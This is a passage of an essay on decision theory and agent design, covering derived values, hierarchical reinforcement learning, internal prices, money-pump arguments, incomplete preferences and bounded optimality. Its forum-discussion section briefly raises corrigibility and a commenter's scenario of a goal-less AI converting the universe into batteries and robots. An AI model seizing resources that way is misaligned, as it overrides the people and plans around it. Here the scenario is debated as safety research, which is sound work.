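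Dean and Lin proposed in 1995 that the agent should start with guesses, solve the subtasks, use the results to correct the guesses, and repeat. Dietterich explains that this converges on the best plan the division allows, but solving everything repeatedly is not always faster than solving the original problem once. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, describe the same dilemma: ignoring exit values risks bad behaviour, but storing them can take a lot of memory because they depend on everything that happens later. They argue that an agent can often avoid both problems by building exit values from the values of higher-level tasks.

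Another remedy is to let the agent switch subtasks before finishing the current one. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in a small grid where moves sometimes go astray and each step carries a penalty of 1. They varied whether the agent finished each subtask or chose again at every step, and which of these two procedures it had learned to choose subtasks for.

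| The agent learned to choose subtasks on the assumption that it would | Total if it finishes each subtask | Total if it chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Finish each one | −12 | −11 |
| Choose again at every step | −14 | −8 |

Choosing again saves one step on average, and learning with that freedom in mind saves three more. The worst result belongs to an agent that picks subtasks as if it could abandon them and then can't. Freedom to choose again has its own cost, because the agent needs reliable values for every situation and not just for those where a subtask ends. Liu and Jing prove that, for an agent whose choices were optimal under its old habit, choosing again never hurts if there are only two levels of tasks. With more levels it can hurt, because the lower parts may be working for different rewards. (Whether an agent should stick to a plan for other reasons is a question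 for the section on rules.)

### Prices inside an agent

In *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning* (Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes, 2008), exit scores become payments. The part of the program that assigns a subtask pays the part that carries it out, according to how useful the resulting situation is to the rest of the system. In the robot's case, leaving by the upper door would earn 4 more than leaving by the lower. The method did well in tests, but the paper offers no proof that it finds the best overall plan. AIhub's *Decentralized reinforcement learning global decision making via local economic transactions* (2020) describes a related system, a society of simple agents that trade with one another. The system's developers prove that their incentive mechanism is optimal.

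Prices work best when the parts compete for something that can be divided. Suppose a translation agency splits 100 hours of an editor's time between two projects. Eva's project returns 20√*x* from *x* hours and Tom's returns 10√*y* from *y* hours. A little more time is worth 10/√*x* per hour on Eva's project and 5/√*y* on Tom's. If these rates differed, the agency could gain by moving time from one project to the other, so they are equal at the best split. That makes *x* four times *y*, which gives Eva 80 hours and Tom 20. The total return is 223.6, compared with 212.1 for an equal split.

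If the director tells Eva and Tom to do as well as they can, each will ask for all 100 hours. So she charges their projects a price *p* for each hour. Eva now maximises 20√*x* − *px*, so she asks for 100/*p*² hours, and Tom asks for 25/*p*². Together they want 125/*p*², which equals 100 when *p* is √1.25, or about 1.118. At that price Eva asks for 80 hours and Tom for 20, though neither knows anything about the other's project.

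The director doesn't need to know the formulas either. At a price of 1, she would get requests for 125 hours and raise the price. At 1.25, she would get requests for 80 hours and lower it.

Eva and Tom treat an hour of editing as a cost in its own right, though it only matters because of what the editor could do elsewhere. Like any stored value, the price can become outdated. If the editor cuts her time to 50 hours, the director will notice, because Eva and Tom will still request 100 at the old price. But if the agency comes to care only half as much about what Eva's project produces and nobody tells Eva, the requests will still total exactly 100 hours and nothing will look wrong, even though the best split is now 50 hours each.

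The method also needs diminishing returns. Suppose Eva's project returns *x*²/50 instead, so that each hour is worth more than the one before. The best split gives her about 98 hours and Tom about 2, for a total return of 206, but no price produces this split. At a price below 2 an hour, Eva asks for all 100 hours and Tom asks for more than 6, which is more than the hours available. Above 2, Eva asks for none, and over 90 hours go unused. At exactly 2, Eva would take all 100 hours or none, but not 98, so the director has to assign the hours herself.

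Prices also go wrong when one part's work affects another's. Suppose the returns are the original ones, but each hour spent on Eva's project reduces the value of Tom's by 0.5, because it introduces terms that he later has to replace. A single price for hours still gives Eva 80 hours and Tom 20, for a total value of 183.6. If the director also charges Eva 0.5 an hour for the damage, the price at which all the editor's time is used falls to about 0.79, Eva gets 60 hours and Tom 40, and the total rises to 188.2. This kind of dependence can therefore be corrected if somebody knows about it and can estimate its size.

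Some goods have no single stable outcome in a market. A commenter on *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* gives the example of a luxury handbag. A rich man buys one, and a poorer man copies him to look rich. The rich man loses interest because the bag is no longer exclusive, then the poorer man does too, and the bag becomes exclusive again. Demand never settles, so the bag has no stable price. Two social networks that each become more valuable as more people use them have two stable outcomes, and either could persist.

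### Constraints that come with a subgoal

In that post, Wentworth and Lorell argue that subgoals in general come with tacit conditions like the baker's. Their fuller example is a chef who cares only about a restaurant's long-term success. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so while baking today's cake he avoids wasting anything that a future dish might need. He also works alongside other chefs, so if he uses some eggs, he puts the rest back where the others will look for them or tells the others where the eggs are.

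The same goes for resources that are useful for almost everything, such as clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who wanted only his cake might grab as much of these as he could. A chef who wants the cake for the restaurant's sake leaves them free for his colleagues, and wipes down a counter when he is best placed to do it. Wentworth and Lorell think this behavior looks much like corrigibility, the AI safety term for an agent's willingness to let others correct it or shut it down.

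They say that a subgoal needs no "special sauce" to carry these constraints. That is true of a chef who knows what his cake is for. Dietterich's robot is a counterexample if the claim is meant to cover any part that an agent sets to work on a subgoal. Leaving the room was only a means to a further goal, but the part of the program in charge of leaving had no information about what lay beyond the doors, so it had no basis for choosing the better one. Someone has to work out the constraints and pass them on, which reduces the effort that delegation saves.

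A commenter offers another explanation for the baker's restraint. A higher goal usually produces several subgoals at once, and none of them is important enough to override the rest. On this view, the restraint comes from competition among subgoals rather than from the nature of subgoals themselves. The two explanations predict different behavior when one subgoal matters far more than all the others. If the cake needed only cocoa, the baker would have no reason to spare the eggs, which suggests that the commenter is at least partly right.

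### A mind with no final goal

Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether a mind needs a terminal goal at all. It must be able to handle subgoals anyway, so perhaps its top-level goals could be of the same kind. Such a mind would avoid interfering with the subgoals that most agents share, whatever those agents ultimately want. They suggest this as a safer design for AI but have not yet defined it formally. They propose to begin by splitting some class of problems into subproblems and writing out the constraints on each.

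Several commenters asked who would set the constraints. One pointed out that the restaurant seems to lack an owner. The chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed, and without that shared aim, they would lose their reason to care about one another's eggs. The commenter predicted that an agent with only instrumental goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since those are useful for nearly anything.

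A reply in the thread denies this. Each subgoal would be a problem with constraints, and taking over the universe would violate them by interfering with so many other plans. The mind might still build batteries and robots on a large scale, but would leave them available for others to use. The reply assumes that many different final goals lead to roughly the same constraints, so the mind can keep the constraints and forget the goals.

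The commenter then drew a useful distinction between two ways of protecting an end. An agent can check each action against the end, or it can limit itself to actions that are unlikely to do damage, such as small and reversible ones. An agent without a final goal can only do the second. The commenter expects fixed limits to be either so loose that a clever agent gets around them or so tight that it can hardly act. An agent that answers to someone can stop and ask when it nears a limit, but an agent with no final goal may have nobody to ask.

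Another commenter illustrates the difficulty with a restaurant that has to close for renovation. No chef can cook or earn anything during the closure, so it conflicts with nearly all of the restaurant's subgoals, yet it may be the best thing for the restaurant. A mind that respected only the usual subgoals would never renovate, because the case for closing depends entirely on the end those subgoals serve.

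It also matters whose subgoals count. According to a further comment, the chefs' consideration for one another does little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches.

A commenter in this discussion suggested that a single powerful AI, unable to plan every robot's movements jointly, would set up an imaginary market with prices for iron ore and robot-hours. Respecting other subgoals would then mean respecting property rights within that market. Another commenter replied that this works in general if agents never prefer less of a good to more, and if one agent's demand doesn't depend on what others have. These conditions aren't sufficient, because Eva's project with increasing returns meets both and still has no workable price.

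The comparison also counts against dropping the final goal. The figure of 1.118 for an hour of the editor's time depended on what the two projects were worth to the agency. If Eva's project were worth half as much, the right figure would be 0.71. The editor's time would be worth something under nearly any set of ends, which supports the idea that some constraints are common to many goals. But how much to give up for an hour depends on the ends, so a mind without any can't work it out.

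In the more abstract argument about cycles, each goal is a dot with an arrow to every goal it serves. A terminal goal has no arrow leading out. If there are finitely many goals and none is terminal, anyone who follows the arrows must eventually return to a dot they have already passed. The commenter who raised this concludes that such a mind would consist of "nothing but cycles", which is slightly too strong, since some goals could lead into a cycle without belonging to it. The commenter's example is a video game in which you kill monsters to gain experience and gain experience to get better at killing monsters. Players also enjoy a sense of achievement, so for them the chain does end.

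A cycle of this kind gives its goals a definite positive worth only if something outside the cycle contributes some. Suppose killing monsters is worth 0.9 times as much as the experience it brings, and experience is worth 0.9 times as much as the killing it makes possible. Then killing is worth 0.81 times its own value, so both must be worth 0. If both factors are exactly 1, the two values must be equal but could be any number. Such a cycle is not a cycle of preferences like Dana's over the bicycles, and it doesn't make an agent a money pump.

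### Managed and unmanaged goals

A 2026 proposal would replace the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals with one between managed and unmanaged goals. Suppose you want caffeine and decide to get coffee, but the coffee machine is broken and you settle for tea. You don't want the part of you that was fetching coffee to keep pulling you towards the café. According to the proposal, minds therefore manage such parts by restricting what each one may consider, and can alter it or switch it off. An unmanaged goal isn't controlled in this way. The difference is one of degree, though the proposal suggests that most goals lie towards one end or the other.

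Managing the parts through restrictions that block a few harmful ideas tends to block many useful ones too. The proposal's alternative is to choose parts that can be trusted because their own values, such as honesty, already incline them to cooperate.

One critic, who had worked in computational neuroscience, objected that people have a single capacity for planning, which different goals occupy in turn, rather than rival planners. In the critic's view, simple associations with past rewards determine which goal occupies it, not strategic planning by the goals themselves, though the critic admits that the evidence is indirect. Others found this hard to reconcile with their own experience. In one example, someone trying to save money felt an urge to order a pizza very quickly, before he could notice the cost. However, a single planner taking up different goals in turn could also behave this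 way.

The distinction between managed and unmanaged goals is useful, but it can't replace the one between instrumental and terminal goals, because the first depends on what can stop a goal and the second on why the agent has it. Dana's rate of €100 for an evening is instrumental in origin, but nothing in her routine prompts her to review or drop it, so she still uses it even though the debt that justified it is gone. Her love of her daughter is terminal, but she manages it closely whenever she has a deadline.

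## When others can exploit the agent

The maze agents that went out of their way for useless keys lost only time, because nobody was selling keys. Suppose an agent trades keys and chests for money. It once calculated that a key was worth €10 to it and a chest €6, and stored both figures. It now has plenty of keys, so if it recalculated, it would value another key at €2 and a chest still at €6.

If the agent always uses its stored values, it has one consistent ranking. It will pay up to €4 to swap a chest for a key, and it will swap back only if somebody pays it at least €4. A dealer therefore can't profit from a series of swaps that leaves the agent with what it started with. But a dealer can keep selling it keys at €9 each until the dealer runs out of keys or the agent runs out of money.

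Suppose the agent uses its stored values when it is hurried and recalculates when it is calm. In the morning rush it has a chest, values a key at €4 more than the chest, and pays the dealer €3 to swap. That evening it recalculates, values the chest at €4 more than the key, and pays €3 to swap back. The agent has the same chest and €6 less, and the dealer has his key back and can repeat the trades the next day. In a month he takes €180 with one key. He would need 20 keys to take the same sum from the first agent at €9 a sale.

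| Trade | Gain by the stored values | Gain by fresh calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a key for €9 | +1 | −7 |
| Swap chest for key, paying €3 | +1 | −7 |
| Swap key for chest, paying €3 | −7 | +1 |
| Both swaps together | −6 | −6 |

### Loss by whose standard?

The agent that buys keys at €9 loses when judged by its original ends, but not by its operative preferences. The agent that swaps back and forth loses €6 by either standard, since it ends up with the same chest and less money. An outsider can therefore recognize the second agent's loss without knowing anything about keys, but needs to know what the first agent wants keys for to recognize its loss.

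The philosophy paper *Rational choice* defines an agent as rational if its choices never lead it to an outcome that it would not have picked from everything available at the start. Our second agent doesn't meet this definition. Given a free choice between the chest, the key less €3 and the chest less €6, it would take the key when hurried and the chest when calm, but never the chest less €6, which is what it ends up with. The buyer of keys is rational by this definition, because it would choose a key over €9.

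The paper defends this definition by arguing that we can talk an irrational agent out of its choices by appealing to its own standards, but can't do this to a rational one without additional resources. With a derived value we usually have an additional resource, because we can ask what the key is for. An agent that wants keys for opening chests couldn't dismiss that question, though someone who collects them for pleasure could.

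The second agent's preferences are consistent at any one moment, so it is less clear that they should count as inconsistent. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends the view that exploitable preferences are irrational, but he holds the agent's preferences fixed throughout each series of trades. He uses this to answer an objection from the philosopher Brian Hedden. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two rational players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Hedden suggests that an agent's earlier and later selves can fail in the same blameless way. Gustafsson replies that the selves in his examples, unlike the two players, have the same preferences.

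The morning and evening agents rank keys differently, so this reply doesn't apply to them. I think the comparison with two players still fails because both selves want keys for the same purpose, so at most one of their figures can be right.

Any behaviour would count as consistent if an agent's defender could relabel goods freely, for example by treating "a key bought in a hurry" and "a key bought calmly" as different goods, each with its own consistent price. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. By this test, an umbrella in the rain is different from an umbrella in the sun, but the two keys are the same because they open the same locks whatever the buyer's mood was.

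### Looking ahead

The best-known defence against a money pump is foresight. In the earlier example, Dana prefers the red bicycle to the blue, the blue to the green and the green to the red, and a dealer took €3 from her by trading her from green to blue to red and back to green. If she knows the whole series in advance, she can reason backwards from the last trade. She would accept that trade, so accepting the second would leave her with green and €3 poorer. She prefers to keep blue, so she buys it for €1 and stops.

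Gustafsson agrees that this defeats the standard pump. But *Money Pump with Foresight* describes another that foresight can't stop, because the exploiter persists after a refusal. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, improve on it. In their version Dana has the green bicycle, and the dealer announces three offers:

1. She can pay him €1 to go away.
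2. If she refuses, he will offer red for green.
3. If she refuses that too, he will offer blue for green.

If she reached the third offer, she would take blue. The second offer is therefore a choice between red and blue, and she would take red. That makes the first a choice between red and green less €1, so she pays €1 to keep the green bicycle, which she could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

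The earlier pump was weaker because it required Dana to trust that she would choose sensibly later, even at points she could reach only by having already chosen badly. In this pump, each choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the series, so the argument requires much less of that trust. If small payments never change her preferences, she can lose more than a million dollars over a longer series.

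Dana could instead refuse any option that might lead to something she wouldn't have picked from the full list. Arif Ahmed defended a rule like this in 2017, and Gustafsson notes that Cubitt and Sugden (2001) had suggested a similar idea. She would never pick green less €1 from a list that included green, so she turns down the first offer. Gustafsson gets round the rule by adding chance. In a bicycle version of his example, Dana has a raffle ticket that is equally likely to win her any of the three. The dealer says that once she has won a bicycle, he will offer to swap it for the one she prefers to it, at a price of €2. She knows she will accept the swap, whichever bicycle she wins, and will then have had the same even chances, less €2. So she pays him €1 now to stay away. The rule can't help, because whether or not she pays him now, she expects to end up with something worse than the raffle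 by itself.

Foresight can protect the agent with the key and chest if it has time to look ahead. In the morning, it would only have to notice that it will swap back in the evening and end up with the same chest and €6 less. But it was using stored values because it had no time to calculate, and looking two trades ahead may well take longer than working out what a key is worth.

The agent can even lose money by looking ahead in the evening. Suppose the dealer will come one last time tomorrow morning. The calm agent predicts that it will give up a chest worth €6 and another €3 for a key worth €2, a loss of €7, so it would pay him €5 tonight not to come. *Rational choice* proves more generally that an agent that is irrational in the paper's sense but looks ahead will, in some situation, prefer having an outcome forced on it to choosing for itself. The paper's example is a party guest who wants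 exactly one glass of wine but always takes a second when offered one. She would like the host to limit her to one.

### Refusing to go back

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post about the argument in Gustafsson's book, objects that the victim of the standard pump behaves as if each choice were its last, and that an agent with a memory could refuse to buy back what it had just given up.

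Our agent could adopt that rule, but the result depends on which trade comes first. If it starts with the chest, it swaps for the key in the morning and then refuses to swap back. This leaves it €7 worse off, judged by its original ends, whereas completing the circle would have cost only €6. From the second day onwards, the agent is better off with the rule, because its loss stays at €7 instead of rising to €12. If the agent starts with the key and the dealer first comes in the evening, it swaps for the chest, gains €1 and then rightly refuses to take the key back.

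The evening trade was never the mistake. It turns something worth €2 into something worth €6 for a payment of €3. Gustafsson makes a similar point in general terms. What an agent should choose depends only on what it can still reach, and the chance to have kept the chest for free is by then a sunk cost. (Some philosophers reply that an agent should stick to its earlier plan regardless, a view that belongs with the discussion of rules.)

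### Noticing the switch

An agent that keeps accounts will eventually notice that it pays €3 in both directions. The obvious fix is to replace the stored €10 with €2, which takes one calculation and stops both the circular trades and the purchases at €9.

The agent could also stop the pump by never recalculating. It would then be consistent, but the dealer would go back to selling it keys at €9. An agent that treats immunity to pumps as its goal has no reason to prefer the first repair to this one.

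If the agent can't tell which figure is right, it might swap only when both figures favour the swap. It then keeps whichever object it has, and it won't pay €9 for a key. But if it is holding the key, it will refuse to exchange it for the chest even for free, and miss a gain of €4.

### Preferences with gaps

An agent that follows this last policy has incomplete preferences. It prefers neither the key nor the chest, but it isn't indifferent between them either. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. If the agent were indifferent, it would prefer a key plus €1 to a chest. It doesn't, because a key plus €1 is still better than a chest by one set of figures and worse by the other.

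A dealer can exploit gaps in an agent's preferences if the agent swaps whenever *either* figure favours the swap, because the agent is then back to paying for swaps in both directions. But the gaps don't force the agent to choose this way, so Barrington (2023) says in *Absolutist AI* that money-pump arguments show at most that agents with incomplete preferences may do worse than they could have.

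Gustafsson thinks he can do better than "may". Take a woman who has an apple and can't compare it with an orange, even if one of them costs her a cent or two. A dealer makes up to four offers, and the series ends when she accepts one:

1. Pay one cent and keep the apple.
2. Pay two cents and keep the apple.
3. Swap the apple for an orange.
4. Swap the apple for an orange and pay one cent.

Gustafsson assumes that she is cautious, meaning that she won't give up a sure thing for a prospect that might turn out worse and can't turn out better. At the fourth offer she might go either way. Refusing the third could therefore leave her with an orange less a cent, which is worse than an orange, and could not get her anything she prefers to an orange, so she would accept it. At the second she might again go either way. Refusing the first could then cost her two cents instead of one, with no prospect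 of anything she prefers, so she pays the cent, even though refusing all four offers would have left her with the apple for nothing.

In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley proposes a rule that blocks this by forbidding an agent to choose anything she prefers less than an option she has already turned down. By the fourth offer, she has turned down a free orange, so the rule forbids her to pay for one, and she keeps the apple. By the second offer, she has turned down the apple less one cent, so she cannot pay two cents. Under the rule, then, refusing the first offer leads to a free apple or a free orange. The free apple is better than the apple less one cent, and the free orange is not worse, so she refuses.

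Gustafsson would object that the rule lets options that are no longer available influence a present choice. I find the objection weaker here than against refusals based on circular preferences. When Dana refuses the dealer's final offer and keeps the green bicycle, she turns down a blue one she prefers. The woman with the apple has no preference between the apple and the orange, so she gives up nothing by basing her choice on her history. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) present their own argument alongside those of Thornley and Petersen (2023), and conclude that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility.

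### Limits that no price can move

A derived value can also become an absolute limit, such as "never be without a key". Barrington argues for building absolute limits into AI systems. He reasons that if a system concludes that killing millions of people would be best, it is far more likely to have the wrong goals than to be right.

In his model, an agent first compares how gravely each act can be expected to violate its duties, rounding small enough risks to zero. If acts tie, it chooses between them by their ordinary expected value. In one of his examples, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in line, firing will kill Amber, but not firing will let many other people die. If any other chamber is in line, firing will only frighten her. If a 1 per cent risk of killing rounds to zero, Ronnie should fire, because he may save many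 lives. Yet if he knew whether the chamber in line was loaded, he should not fire in either case, since he would be committing a certain killing or frightening Amber for nothing. This breaks Savage's sure-thing principle, under which an act that is right whatever the answer to some question is also right before you know the answer. It also means that Ronnie would pay somebody to keep the answer from him.

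Barrington accepts that agents like Ronnie sometimes bring about worse outcomes than they could have. He denies that this makes them worse off by their own standards, because they don't judge acts by outcomes alone. Having an absolute duty means refusing to break it for the sake of a better outcome.

This is a fair reply for someone who holds the duty for its own sake, but not for an agent that adopted "never be without a key" only because of what keys lead to. A stored value of €10 would stop a seller from charging €11, whereas an absolute limit sets no maximum price. If the agent has €500 and no key, a seller can charge it the full €500 for a key worth €2. Nobody can lead the agent through a cycle of losing trades, since it will never give up its last key, but by its original ends it has still lost €498.

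Absolute limits also cause trouble with small risks. An agent that cares infinitely more about having a key than about money would pay a fixed sum to remove even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the key. Gustafsson calls this willingness to pay fanatical. However, his argument against it is only "almost" a money pump, because the exploiter has to accept a tiny risk.

Rounding small risks to zero prevents the fanaticism, but a dealer can exploit it by splitting a large risk into small ones. He can offer 100 bets, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing the agent its only key. If the agent rounds each risk to zero, it accepts them all and has about a 63 per cent chance of ending up without the key. Barrington raises the same problem for killing and suggests that the agent should round risks to zero less readily once it has taken some. The agent would then have to keep a record of its risks,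 which a rule of "never" did not seem to require.

A limit does protect the agent, however, when the danger is that it will miscalculate. A persuasive dealer might convince the agent that its last key is worth nothing and buy it for a cent, but he can't do that if the agent won't sell the key at any price.

### Values that other people plant

So far the dealer has had to find an agent that already assigned the wrong values to things. It may be easier to supply the values himself. Suppose he tells the agent that there are a hundred locked chests in the next valley. The agent can use that belief to work out what a key is worth, and the value falls if there turn out to be no chests. But if he gets the agent to repeat "you can never have too many keys", he sets the value directly. The slogan gives no reason, so the agent has nothing to check, and no particular event would lead it to stop valuing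 keys so highly.

People accept derived values as terminal because it saves them work, and they are usually right to. A child who learns never to touch the stove is safer than one who waits until they understand burns. But the person who supplies the value may have something to gain from it.

The saying "rent is money thrown away" is a familiar example. Suppose a flat costs €1,000 a month to rent and €1,150 a month to own, counting interest, repairs and taxes and allowing for any likely rise in its price. A tenant who has come to want ownership for its own sake buys the flat. Judged by his original ends, a decent home and some savings, he is €1,800 a year worse off, while the estate agent who taught him the saying earns a commission. The tenant's preferences are consistent, so no test for circular trades would identify him.

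Planted errors are also more dangerous than accidental ones of the same size. An accidental error may never affect a choice, but someone who plants an error can create a situation where it does, and can also rush the decision. A countdown clock beside an offer makes a buyer more likely to rely on whatever figure he already has in mind, even though it doesn't change what the goods are worth.

The best defence is to ask what the thing is for before the seller arrives. Comparing stored values with one another won't help much if the same person supplied them all. It can also help to ask who would lose if you stopped believing the slogan, though the answer proves nothing by itself, because honest advisers are also paid for their advice.

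### Does inconsistency cost people anything?

People rarely meet dealers who repeatedly offer them trades in keys and chests. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016) that there is little evidence that inconsistency leaves people worse off.

Gustafsson cites them for the finding that people don't let themselves be pumped continuously, but he doesn't see this as a problem for the argument. If people change their preferences once they see where the trades lead, they have learned the argument's lesson. He also doesn't claim that pumps are common. He thinks a merely possible pump is enough, because whether someone is rational can't depend on the luck of never meeting an exploiter.

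That answers an objection to the philosophical argument, but it doesn't show that inconsistent people lose money. *Money Pump with Foresight* questions even the philosophical argument's claim that being exploitable proves someone irrational. It does so by comparing its pump with a set of bets against someone who expects to change his probabilities in a way that his present ones don't allow for. Both schemes need a persistent exploiter.

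Rabin and Weizsäcker's narrow bracketers gave up 10p, which is some evidence of a cost, but researchers had designed the problem to produce that loss.

I doubt that comparing consistent people with inconsistent ones is the right test for derived values. Suppose ordinary shops, with no dealer tracking anyone's moods, offer our two agents a key for €9 on ten occasions. The consistent agent always uses its stored value, so it buys ten keys and loses €70 by its original ends. The agent that switches buys only when it is hurried, which happens five times, so it loses €35. The inconsistent agent does better because it gets the value right half the time. A survey that looked only for contradictions would find a fault only in the inconsistent agent.

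## What limited computation justifies

The agent that kept buying keys at its stored price could have avoided the loss by recalculating, but recalculating takes time and effort. An agent should use a stored value unchecked as long as the chance that this causes a loss, multiplied by the size of the loss, is less than what the time and effort of a check are worth. With a 2 per cent chance of losing 30, the expected loss is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6, so the agent shouldn't spend time and effort worth 1 on a check.

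The answer changes if the agent will use the value again. Over ten more uses the expected loss is 6, and one check now prevents all of it. Dana's old rate of €100 for an evening at home costs her €7,200 a year when she sells forty evenings. Even if reworking the rate took a whole evening, worth at most €300 to her, it would pay if the chance of an error that large was above about 4 per cent.

### Deciding whether to check

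The rule needs two estimates, and making them takes effort. In the first example, an agent that leaves the value unchecked loses 0.6 on average, so if working out the chance and the loss uses up 0.5, the agent can save at most 0.1. It could first ask whether the estimates are worth making, but answering that takes effort too, so it would have to ask whether that question is worth answering, and so on without end.

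*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) traces this difficulty to an ideal that the statistician I. J. Good called type II rationality, which means maximising expected utility after subtracting the cost of deliberation. Good applied it to chess programs. With a time limit on each move, the ideal program would examine the lines of play that led it to the best move it could find in time. But identifying those lines is often harder than choosing a move.

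Russell and Subramanian propose judging an agent's whole program rather than its individual decisions. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program its machine can run would do better in its environment. Such an agent doesn't have to justify each calculation it skips. Someone, or some process such as learning, has to find a good program, but every later decision can benefit from that work.

An example shows how far the two standards can differ. Suppose a stored value has a 2 per cent chance of going out of date between one use and the next. The agent loses 3 units each time it uses an outdated value, and 1 unit each time it checks the value and corrects it if necessary. An agent that applies the simple rule afresh each time checks only when the value is more than one-third likely to be wrong, since that is when the expected loss from using it exceeds 1. That takes 21 uses, and the agent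 loses an average of 0.58 per use to mistakes and checks together. A program that checks at every sixth use, without estimating anything, loses only 0.31. Each of its checks loses 1 unit to avoid an expected loss of 0.34 on that occasion, which is a waste under the simple rule, but the check also makes errors less likely in the next five uses.

By this standard, a program may treat a derived value as terminal for long stretches without fault. Which program meets the standard depends on the machine and the environment. If values started going out of date twice as fast, six would no longer be the best interval, and inspecting the program would not reveal this. Russell and Subramanian construct provably bounded-optimal agents only for a simple class of machines, illustrated by an automated mail sorter, so for most agents the standard defines a goal without identifying a program that achieves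 it.

An agent can save a lot of time by working out subgoals before it has to choose. *Beyond the Rational Player* (Hinrichs and Forbus, 2013) describes a program that learns to play Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. The program learns what influences what, for instance that food grown on the surrounding land feeds a city and that irrigation increases the supply, and it derives subgoals from these links. Deriving them again for every decision was unacceptably slow, so the program was made to derive them in advance and store them. Retrieving a stored link between a goal and its subgoal was between 36 and 250 times faster than computing it.

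Those figures measure the time to obtain one fact, not how well the program plays. But like the shopper with the car keys, the program can act without rechecking its reasons and still change what it does when those reasons no longer hold. It keeps the link from irrigation to food to the larger goal and revises the stored network when it learns more about the game, so it saves time without giving irrigation any value of its own.

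### When consistency is the expensive part

In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Modibo Camara (2021) asks what an agent with limited time can do if it also has to be consistent. Camara considers someone who makes many decisions at once, with chance affecting every result, such as an investor choosing among thousands of shares. Her choices are consistent if they maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function. They are tractable if the time she needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the description of her options. Camara also assumes a version of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that no fast method exists for certain well-known hard problems. Nobody has proved the conjecture, but most computer scientists believe it.

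Take first the case where the decisions are interchangeable, as a euro from one share is as good as a euro from another. Camara proves that choices can then be both consistent and tractable only if the utility function is a plain sum:

U(*x*₁, ..., *x*ₙ) = *f*(*x*₁) + ... + *f*(*x*ₙ)

Someone with this utility function values each result as though the others didn't exist, which is the narrow bracketing seen in the earlier gambles. An investor who cares only about her total income meets the condition only if she is indifferent to risk. If the decisions aren't interchangeable, they can have a few links between them. For example, someone choosing a home, sunscreen and a winter coat can find the best sunscreen and the best coat for each possible location, then pick the location. The number of links has to stay small as the number of decisions grows.

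A person whose real aim isn't a sum therefore has to act on values that aren't hers if she insists on being consistent and quick, and Camara proves that the result can be arbitrarily bad. The proof uses options like these. Dana faces 100 decisions and 102 equally likely futures. In each decision, she can take a narrow ticket or a broad one. Each narrow ticket pays €1 in a single future that no other narrow ticket covers, and every broad ticket pays €1 in each of the last two futures. Her utility is the square root of her total winnings.

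| Method | What she wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Value each ticket separately | €100 in 2 futures, nothing in the other 100 | 0.20 |
| Take every narrow ticket | €1 in 100 futures | 0.98 |
| Decide in order, counting earlier choices | €1 in 101 futures | 0.99 |

When she values each ticket separately, a broad ticket always looks twice as good as a narrow one, so she takes a hundred broad tickets and gets about a fifth of the best possible result. With 10,000 such decisions, she would get 2 per cent of the best possible result.

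The last row uses a greedy algorithm. Dana makes the decisions in order, taking account of the tickets she already holds and ignoring those still to come. She takes a broad ticket first. A second one would raise her utility from 1 to 1.41 in two futures, a total gain of 0.83, while a narrow ticket would raise it from 0 to 1 in one future, so she takes narrow tickets from then on. Camara shows that this method guarantees at least half of the best possible payoff when having more never makes things worse and returns are diminishing. For a large class of aims, including the square root of a total, no method that is both consistent and tractable can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible payoff as the number of decisions grows.

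The greedy algorithm gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones, so the slightest advantage in an earlier decision outweighs any advantage in later ones. This violates continuity, the axiom of expected utility under which a small enough change in the odds never reverses a strict preference. Camara also describes a method that runs both a consistent procedure and the greedy algorithm, then keeps whichever result better serves the person's real aim. This method never does worse than the consistent procedure and sometimes does better, but its choices follow no fixed ranking because its standard changes with the options.

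In Camara's first theorem, the agent that is both quick and consistent values each part for its own sake. Treating means as ends saves it effort without making it inconsistent, contrary to a common assumption, but it loses fidelity to the original end.

Camara answers two objections in a later summary, *Tractable Choice*. The first is that people aren't Turing machines, the idealised computers in the proofs. Camara replies that the results only require assuming that people can't quickly solve problems that no known method solves quickly. The second is that the theory is based on the worst case. A method might solve 99 per cent of problems in a minute and need a year for the rest, and a sensible person would give up after a minute and guess. Camara agrees that this may be reasonable, but points out that it isn't consistent in the required sense, because the axioms require the best choice every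 time.

That reply is correct, but it narrows what the theorem supports. Someone can avoid the dilemma by following the axioms nearly always and guessing on the hard cases, so the result justifies occasional lapses more clearly than wholesale inconsistency. The theorem also concerns growing numbers of decisions, so it has little bearing on a person who faces only four decisions.

### A different reward for a limited planner

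Camara's agent changes its method of choosing, but a designer can instead change an agent's aim. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, separate the designer's reward, which measures success, from the agent's reward, which guides its behaviour. They then search for the agent reward that produces the best results for the designer.

In their first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms on a grid of three dead-end corridors, each three squares long. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and from the worst starting point it needs to plan eight steps ahead to foresee eating a worm. If it plans fewer steps, often none of its plans reaches a worm, so all its actions look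 equally good and it picks one at random.

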